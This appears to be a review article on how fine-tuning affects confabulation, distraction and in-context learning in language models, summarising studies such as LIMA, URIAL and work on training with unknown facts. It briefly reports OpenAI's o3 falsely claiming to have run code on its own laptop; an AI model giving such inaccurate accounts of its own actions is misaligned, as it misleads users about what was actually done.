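# Confabulation, distraction and weak in-context learning in fine-tuned language models over long tasks

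## Base models, fine-tuning and the three failures

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the text of a very large corpus, which produces a base model. In post-training, they fine-tune the base model in several ways until it answers questions and follows instructions like an assistant. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are products of post-training.

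Base models have three well-known failures, all of which can survive into the tuned assistant.

Confabulation is stating something false fluently and with no sign of doubt. Many researchers call this "hallucination". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a fine-tuned model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

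Distraction occurs when text in the prompt that should not affect the answer, called a distractor, affects it anyway. For example, a word problem about the price of six apples mentions that the shopkeeper is 52, and the model uses 52 in its calculation.

Weak in-context learning is poor use of the examples or information in a prompt. For example, a prompt might show several film reviews with the labels swapped, so that praise is labeled "negative", and the model still labels the next review in the usual way. Overriding an expectation like this is a different skill from picking up a familiar task from examples. A model can also fail to learn from its own past attempts, as when an agent (a model that acts through tools in a loop) reads an error message and runs the same command again.

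### What training on prediction produces

Pretraining minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a document from the corpus, $p$ is the distribution of such documents, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives $x$. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it, so the loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the token that came next. The formula has no term for truth, so a base model tends to write true sentences to the extent that the corpus makes them likely.

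One might blame the corpus for the false ones, since it contains plenty of errors. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-fitted base model would produce falsehoods even if every training document were correct. They begin with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible errors. Now test the sorter on a mixture, half of it true text and half random errors, and write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model itself generates errors then obeys

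$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because as long as it is not zero a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss.

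For example, if the corpus never mentions a person's birthday, no sorter can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The sorter does little better than a coin toss, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is close to one half and the bound on generated errors is close to 1. A classical method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how common such missing facts are from the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample. So if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus occur only once, a base model should confabulate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a similar bound for a simpler setting without prompts.

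The proof covers calibrated models, so it does not rule out eliminating confabulation through post-training. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise printed "I don't know" would make no false statements, though it would be useless as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues think confabulation persists after tuning largely because of how developers grade models. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with probability $q$ of being right scores $q$ points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

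The same loss also explains the sensitivity to stray text. Almost any earlier detail in an ordinary document can help predict what follows, such as a misspelling, a date format or a name that occurs once. Training therefore strengthens the model's response to all such details, and the loss does not separate instructions from noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical continuation from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a 1961 convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, replied to the same words with Bush's name and the dates of both his terms.

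Strong expectations from pretraining can also lead a model to neglect the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a finding that models asked whether a conclusion follows from a premise may neglect the premise and rely instead on whether the conclusion appeared in their pretraining data.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed once training ends. During a session, its only new information is what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The next session starts with the same weights and an empty window, so a user or a scaffold (the software that gives an agent its tools, notes and memory) has to restore to the prompt anything that should carry over. An agent's ability to benefit from experience therefore depends on in-context learning, and its notes can contain confabulations and distractors.

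### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with imitation. Developers collect prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and continue next-token training on them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{imit}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss has the same form as in pretraining; only the data have changed. For InstructGPT, an early model of this type, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with answers that hired labelers had written.

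Preference training comes next. Labelers rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model $r$ to predict the rankings. Its loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

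$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

over prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to it. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and without the penalty the training would exploit its mistakes. In InstructGPT the reference was the model after imitation, so the penalty tied the final model to the raw base model only at one remove. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewards the prediction of ordinary pretraining text, which pulls towards the base model's original task. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, solves the same problem from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

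According to Lambert, models mostly learn style from rankings, including tone, length, layout and other qualities that are hard to write down. They can learn substance too, because labelers may rank a response lower when they notice an invented fact. But labelers' judgments are noisy, and those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Character training applies these tools to personality. Companies disclose little about their methods, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete recipe. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and malicious ones. A teacher model answered prompts in character, a student model answered the same prompts plainly, and preference training taught the student to favour the teacher's answers. The student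 then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained to imitate them. Across three small open models, the procedure had little or no effect on scores in common tests of ability. When a user asked where to buy steroids, one of the models declined in every character shown in the paper, changing only how it phrased the refusal.

Outcome training replaces the reward model with a program that checks results. The reward might be 1 if the answer to a maths problem is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Lambert dates the method's usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to the Tülu 3 project of 2024. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous. Its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million that its base model had needed. The share of compute spent on reinforcement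 learning has grown since.

Character training is clearly style tuning, and so is imitation of general example answers, which mainly teaches format and tone. Imitation of worked solutions or new facts is less clearly so. Preference training is closer to style tuning, though it also encourages accuracy to some extent. Outcome training differs from all of these because it rewards a correct result however the model phrases it. Lambert draws a similar distinction when rejecting the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the claim that post-training teaches little beyond format, arguing that it may hold for light tuning but not for the heavy reinforcement learning used to train current models.

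### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of how style tuning can change a text predictor's behavior so much while adding so little ability. Many researchers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have found it useful. To predict a novel or a forum thread well, a model has to represent the people in it, including their aims, beliefs and habits of speech. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can write as many different characters, or personas. Post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. The model is related to the Assistant roughly as an author is to a character in a story.

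One piece of evidence is that researchers in 2021 got a serviceable assistant out of a base model without fine-tuning, by placing fourteen sample conversations in the prompt. Another is a study, cited by Marks and colleagues, that found an "Assistant axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how assistant-like its current persona is. The same axis exists in the base model, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans.

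In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) gives a more troubling account from the same starting point. According to Jan's summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the first assistants required a model to predict a character that its training data contained nothing about. A few instructions and some training towards helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness constrained that character only lightly. The rest of the character was filled in over time, as text about AI systems entered the training data of later ones. In a later post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports an impression that the personas have become less coherent even as the models have become more capable.

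The distinction between author and character matters most for the three failures. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed the claim, in which case changing the character's personality won't help. They attribute many of AI assistants' odd mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" or ranking 9.11 above 9.9, to limits of the underlying predictor.

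Confabulation involves both the predictor and the character. The predictor may lack a fact such as someone's birthday, but whether the model bluffs about it is partly a matter of character. Chen and colleagues (2025), whom Marks and colleagues cite, found internal directions for evil, sycophancy and the propensity to hallucinate, and training data could raise or lower that propensity. Style tuning might therefore reduce bluffing without teaching the model any new facts. Distraction and weak in-context learning look more like faults of the predictor, since it is hard to name a personality trait that would keep the shopkeeper's age out of the sum. On the persona view, style tuning should help less with these two failures, and outcome training should help more because it can change how the model computes an answer.

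A model's persona can also lead to false claims. For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes generated the claim that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, which is consistent with a persona built largely from human examples.

The account has gaps, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete it is. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a pleasant task and a harmful one. It wrote the result that led to the pleasant task 88% of the time and the result that led to the harmful task 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Its base model stayed near even odds over many variants of the test. Fine-tuning had evidently changed more than which character the model plays. Marks and colleagues also cite small models that seem to have learned chess skills from scratch during fine-tuning,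 and they expect more post-training to give models more opportunity to learn in this way.

### Removed, hidden or made worse

If a tuned model fails less often than its base model on a test, and the improvement holds when the wording, format or length of the task changes, then tuning has removed the failure. Letter counting is probably an example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, produced from the same base model by outcome training, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably gets such counts right.

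If a failure is rare in ordinary use but returns when conditions change, fine-tuning has hidden it. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model continued the text as if the sentence were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem.

Tuning has made the failure worse if the tuned model does worse than the base model on the same items. During preference training, InstructGPT's scores fell below GPT-3's on several public tests, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Adding a term for pretraining text to the training objective greatly reduced these drops.

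A model can lower its rate of confabulation by abstaining (declining to answer), so a falling error rate doesn't necessarily mean that it has learned more facts. Ouyang and colleagues saw some of this when they instructed their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure. The tuned models erred towards truthful but uninformative replies, which may be just what a user wants, although the models had gained no knowledge.

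### The matched comparison

Telling these outcomes apart requires testing a base model and its tuned version on the same items, each with a prompt that suits it. Choosing suitable prompts is the hardest part. A base model continues documents, so it may respond to a bare question with a list of further questions, and it does best when the prompt contains several solved examples. A tuned model works best with the chat format used in its training. Giving both the same raw text puts one of them at a disadvantage unrelated to the failure under study.

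Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3, a base model of the same size, 85% of the time. When GPT-3 received a prompt with examples, the figure fell to 71%. An even match would be 50%, so a better prompt alone closed 14 of the 35 points. Two of the authors had each spent only an hour looking for good prompts, and the team kept the one that scored best with the reward model. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the input, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. This is early evidence that tuning reduces confabulation, though it pools models of several sizes and compares only the start and end of a tuning process with several stages.

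Examples in the prompt create another problem because they influence the content of a model's answers as well as the format. If none of the example answers is "I don't know", a base model will seldom give that answer, and a comparison of abstention rates will partly measure the choice of examples. Careful studies therefore use several sets of examples, or give the tuned model the same examples inside its chat format. For multiple-choice questions, they can also compare the probabilities each model assigns to the options instead of its written answers.

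## What a thousand training examples change

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little post-training a base model needs to work as an assistant. They trained LLaMA 65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, to imitate 1,000 example answers, without preference training or reinforcement learning.

Six hundred of the examples came from the Stack Exchange question sites and the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from a collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared one style. For instance, the team dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and began many of its own answers by acknowledging the question.

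The experiment tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Lambert rejects for heavily trained models. Zhou and colleagues first stated the hypothesis as follows: a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for post-training.

On confabulation, the hypothesis agrees with the persona view: such tuning might reduce bluffing but could not supply a fact the model lacks.

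### How people judged LIMA

The researchers collected one answer to each of 300 prompts from the tuned model, also called LIMA, and from five other assistants. Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs and could say that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer as better or no worse in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference training. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated 25 as excellent, 19 as acceptable and 6 as failing to do what the prompt required.

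None of these tests checked facts systematically, and some of the sample answers contain confabulations. In reply to a user who wanted to drug a neighbor's barking dog, LIMA wrote that it had used Benadryl on dogs before. In a conversation about time travel, it named Neil Armstrong as the first person to step on the Moon, then wrote an essay in which Buzz Aldrin stepped out first.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples each consisted of one prompt and one answer, and in 6 of 10 live conversations the model failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. Retraining the base model with 30 dialogues added to the set reduced failures from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that the base model could already converse, since 30 examples could hardly have taught it to. The result is encouraging for long tasks, but it comes from ten chats of a few turns each.

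A critical forum post, *MetaAI*, objected that the paper reported no standard benchmarks, so nobody could tell whether LIMA's answers were accurate. It also objected to the headline figures counting ties in LIMA's favor. Using a simple statistical model to split the ties, the post estimated that people preferred LIMA to GPT-4 about 29% of the time. The team ran its 30 safety prompts only on LIMA, so there was no comparison for its 80% rate of safe responses. One commenter thought the critique was overstated, because benchmarks also have faults and GPT-4 was the strongest model available. That is a fair defense of using human judges, but a preference test still can't show whether people chose an answer because it was correct or because it was appealing.

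### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned model answer a question, always taking the most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question plus the tuned model's answer so far, and noted where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position "unshifted" if the token ranked first, "marginal" if it ranked second or third, and "shifted" if it ranked lower.

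Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens that Llama 2 7B's chat version produced were unshifted, and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, with 5% to 7% of positions shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank", "cannot" and "sorry", which set the tone, organise the answer or begin a refusal. In an answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name, weight and length were all at unshifted positions. The chat and base models differed less as an answer went on.

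This is good evidence that a tuned model draws on the same store of facts as its base model, but weaker evidence about errors. If both models rank the same false date first, the position counts as unshifted, so agreement would also be high if tuning had left a confabulation in place. The base model also continues the tuned model's text in this test instead of writing its own answer, and an opening like "Thank you for asking! The" may already have steered it towards a good answer. Finally, the percentages give every token equal weight. If 6% of the tokens in a 200-token answer are shifted, that is 12 tokens, and one of them could be the digit or the "not" that decides whether the answer is true.

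Lin and colleagues then built URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens that makes a base model behave like an assistant without any training. It contains general instructions and three sample exchanges in a chatbot's style. GPT-4 graded the answers for factual accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 3.14 with a bare template and 4.16 with URIAL, close to the chat version's 4.26. For two stronger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, the base version with URIAL scored slightly higher than the tuned version. Much of the apparent gain in accuracy from tuning therefore disappears in a matched comparison, where the base model also has a suitable prompt.

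Tuned models sometimes lost knowledge. Asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly gave the new name, while the tuned Mistral 7B Instruct answered that the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which imitation training on machine-written instructions cut Llama 13B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3. They thought tuning might still be necessary for mathematics, coding and agents, and did not present URIAL as a full replacement for it.

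Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared whole answers instead of tokens. On 434 contested questions, Llama 2 7B's answers averaged 37 words and mostly took one side, whereas its chat version's answers averaged 412 words and usually presented both sides. Most of the material that the base model produced and the chat model left out was unhelpful, such as a block of computer data in place of an answer. Tuning reduces this kind of irrelevance, which is a different fault from being misled by a distractor in the prompt.

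Lake and colleagues also tried to reproduce the tuned models' answers by prompting base models. Given suitable examples and some hints about content, the base models wrote answers that resembled a tuned model's answers as closely as those answers resembled one another. The hints weaken the result a little because they put some of the answer's content into the prompt. With URIAL alone, Llama 2 7B scored 3.64 for factual accuracy on the contested questions, compared with 4.26 for the chat version.

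### More examples, fewer reasoning errors

LIMA's tests mostly involved open-ended requests, where manner counts for a lot. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with checkable answers, including school mathematics, coding and questions that take two steps to answer. They tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples and found that scores followed a power law:

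$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to the data. Each doubling of the examples multiplies the score by the same factor. If $b$ were 4, for instance, it would take 16 times the data to double the score. Within the range they tested, which went up to about 10,000 examples, scores did not level off after a small set as the hypothesis seemed to predict.

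One experiment compared style tuning with training on a task. The researchers tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But style tuning hid the LIMA version's failure from GPT-4o, which compared the two sets of answers using the instructions from the LIMA study. It preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time.

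Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake to see what the extra examples improved. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500.

They also tested the use of new information, which bears on in-context learning. They wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, and put a description of the relevant event in the prompt. Some questions needed only the stated fact, while others needed one more step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news item. The base model answered 49% of the direct questions and 34% of the two-step questions correctly. These figures were 58% and 48% after tuning on LIMA's examples, and 86% and 71% after tuning on worked two-step questions. Style tuning therefore helped the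 model use its prompt, but practice at the task helped considerably more. Format may explain part of the base model's lower scores, because the grader was told to reject responses that merely listed related facts.

The two-step training also reduced, but did not eliminate, invented details about the events. Training a model on the new facts themselves can also make it confabulate. These results all come from training models to imitate worked solutions, so they show that post-training can teach more than style, but they aren't evidence about outcome training.

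### Retraining only the last layer

A language model computes an internal state for each position, layer by layer, and its last layer turns the final state into a score for every possible token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used this structure to measure superficiality. They kept the earlier layers of a base model fixed and adjusted only the last one to match the token probabilities of its chat version as closely as possible on the same text. They reasoned that any gains came from restyling the output, because the processing of the question had not changed.

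Five versions of Llama 2 were compared on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA score counts only answers that are both true and informative, so a model can't raise it by declining to answer.

| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
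| Base model with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
| Tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| Only the last layer adjusted | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

On average, the new last layer recovered 58% of the chat version's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It recovered all of the gain on tests of toxic and unsafe output. The truthfulness figure fits the idea that bluffing is partly a matter of character, because the model often had what it needed for a true answer, and changing how it chose its words was enough to produce one. But TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, so the result may not carry over to obscure facts such as birthdays, which a model may never have learned.

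The mathematics results show that restyling can still leave an answer wrong. In one problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for \$204, \$160 and \$330. The base model just added up the prices per dozen. With the new last layer, it worked out the three amounts correctly, in neat steps, but gave the total as \$894. The chat version gave the correct total, \$694. In the token comparison, this difference would count as a single shifted token, a 6 in place of an 8. A review in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly concludes that much of what tuning changes is stylistic, but that the changes to reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier token studies suggested.

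### The length of the shortest program

By this point, researchers were using "superficial" to mean several different things: few training examples, few changed weights, or a good prompt with no training at all. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed one measure that covers all three. It is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model:

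$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to those weights. The program's length includes any prompt, training data or extra weights inside it, but not $\theta$.

Suppose a program must correctly answer 70% of a set of school mathematics problems like "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" Without a language model, the program would be very long, because it would need its own code for reading English, planning the steps and calculating. With a base model, it might need only a few lines to load the model and place a solved example before each problem. The hypothesis then becomes that, for many hard tasks, a very short program is enough if it can use a pretrained model.

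The measured programs were short. Three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%, and a program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The shortest useful programs contained prompts, longer ones training examples, and the longest extra weights.

Post-training shortened the programs further. The base model Olmo3 7B needed about five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, while for the tuned version anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. The best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 3B. Both models' post-training included GSM8K training material, which may explain some of this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared only the start and end of post-training here, so their result doesn't separate the effect of style tuning from that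 of other stages.

They used the measure to answer earlier critics. The power law that Raghavendra and colleagues found is compatible with the restated hypothesis, since a higher target may require a longer program. They argued against Chen and colleagues that there is no reason to count only changes to the last layer as superficial, and showed that such changes produce long programs with modest scores.

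The restatement makes the debate clearer, but it sets no limit on how long a "short" program may be or how high the score must be. Superficiality therefore becomes a matter of degree, and the hypothesis is harder to refute. The measured lengths are also only upper limits, because no method can guarantee that a shorter program doesn't exist. For the three failures, the most useful result is the jump to 72.2%, which means that many of Olmo3 32B's original errors were failures to use an ability the model already had. The measure is less useful for studying confabulation when the score treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike, and it doesn't cover calibration, which post-training can damage.

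### What a model represents and what it answers

A model may contain the information for a correct answer and still answer wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured the information and the answers separately in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions. Laubrock tested for the information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal states, and determined each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answer words.

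The main task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, most of which the models could not have seen in training. Laubrock scored the answers by sensitivity, written $d'$:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a stronger "AI" preference than a randomly chosen human text, and $z$ converts this chance to a position on the normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 76%, and a negative value means that human texts get the stronger "AI" preference more often than AI texts do. A general bias towards one answer doesn't affect $d'$, since it shifts the preferences for all texts equally.

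The probes did well, with median sensitivities of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and many were below it. With the same plain prompt, the tuned model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and sensitivity fell by 0.34 on average. A fall of that size would lower the AUC of a model that was purely guessing from 50% to about 40%. Where developers had released models from each stage of post-training, most of the drop happened during imitation training.

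There is a decline on average, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop under all three wordings of the prompt. In most conditions the models gave the same answer to nearly every text, so the measure mainly reflects how their preferences ranked the texts, not how many mistakes a user would see.

Laubrock then tested the models on true and false statements, and tuning often helped. Some statements contained a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," and others were plain statements about a variety of facts. The table gives the sensitivity of the answers, which has a maximum of 4.54.

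| Model | Negated, base | Negated, tuned | Varied facts, base | Varied facts, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 1.79 | 1.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 0.81 | 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 1.64 | 1.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 1.61 | 1.34 |

Probes could read the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly in every model, before and after tuning. Four base models failed to use that information in their answers, and tuning largely fixed this. The two Gemma base models rarely gave either answer word, so their figures are less certain. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the improvement also held when the statement came before the question, so it wasn't limited to one prompt. On the varied facts, most base models already answered nearly as well as the probes, and tuning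 changed little. Laubrock concludes that post-training changed answers that fell short of what the model represented, but not answers limited by what it knew. By that reasoning, such tuning could stop a model from misreading a question but would not fill a gap in its knowledge.

The change extended beyond the last layer. Laubrock built hybrids with lower layers from one version of a model and upper layers from the other. In Apertus, using the tuned version's first eight of 32 layers was enough to eliminate the base model's ability to tell AI summaries from human ones. Copying internal states between versions showed that, from the middle of the network onwards, the difference lay mainly at the positions after the text, which contain the request for an answer. The hybrids sometimes did better or worse than both original versions, so they are imperfect evidence of where a change arises.

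Sixteen labeled examples in the prompt improved most models' authorship judgments, but the tuned model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons. Tuning also changed how models responded to a sentence stating what share of the texts came from an AI. When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, the base models' preferences shifted by 6% to 51% of the amount that probability theory prescribes. The preferences of five of the six tuned models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the prescribed amount, partly because their preferences had become more extreme in general.

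The training data may explain why tuning helped with one kind of judgment and hurt another. OLMo 2's imitation data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock's search found none to judge whether a text came from an AI. To test this explanation, he tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news articles. Adding the judgments raised sensitivity from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chats. The features that indicate AI writing in news tend to indicate human writing in chat messages, but the tuned model still treated them as signs of AI.

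This experiment used one small model, and the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen in the official version of OLMo 2, so the cause of that decline is still unknown. The experiment does show that a set of examples not much larger than LIMA's can change which information affects the model's answers, as well as their style. The same examples that made the model good at judging news left it worse than chance on chats, a failure that a test on news alone would have missed.

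## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The example answers in imitation training show a model how to respond, but they also contain facts, and no base model has learned all of them. Suppose one example asks where a place called Benedict is and gives the answer "Hubbard County". If the base model can recall this, training only teaches it to answer in the right format. If it can't, the loss still falls as the model gives "Hubbard County" more probability, so training rewards the model for confidently giving an answer it doesn't know. After many such examples, the model may answer confidently whether or not it can recall the fact.

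By 2023, several researchers, including John Schulman, had suggested that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know teaches it to confabulate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in a controlled experiment.

### Sorting facts by how well the base model knows them

The researchers first had to find out which facts the base model already knew. In their method, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), the model answers each question many times. Because a base model's answer can depend on the solved examples in its prompt, they wrote ten prompts per question, each with four randomly chosen examples. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, whose tokens are chosen partly at random, for a total of 170 answers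 per question.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The correct answer to the question "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?" is "journalist". The model's ten greedy answers included "film director" and "actor" but never "journalist", which rules out the top two categories. Its 160 sampled answers included both "musician" and "journalist", so the fact is WeaklyKnown. If three of the ten greedy answers had been correct, the fact would have been MaybeKnown. The question about Benedict was Unknown because the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County.

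A lucky guess can put a fact in the WeaklyKnown category, especially when there are few plausible answers. The Unknown label seems accurate, since models fine-tuned on other facts correctly answered at most about 3% of the Unknown test questions.

### How unknown facts affect known ones

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on question sets of equal size that contained different shares of Unknown facts. They then tested it on questions about other facts, which it could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining.

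The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the Unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and accuracy was lower the more Unknown examples there were. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

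Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s count the examples of each kind that the model has learned so far. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives 40.6% if the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% if it has learned both. The measured scores were somewhat higher, 43.0% at the early stop and 38.8% after 50 passes, but the drop was about the same size. The damage also spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organizations.

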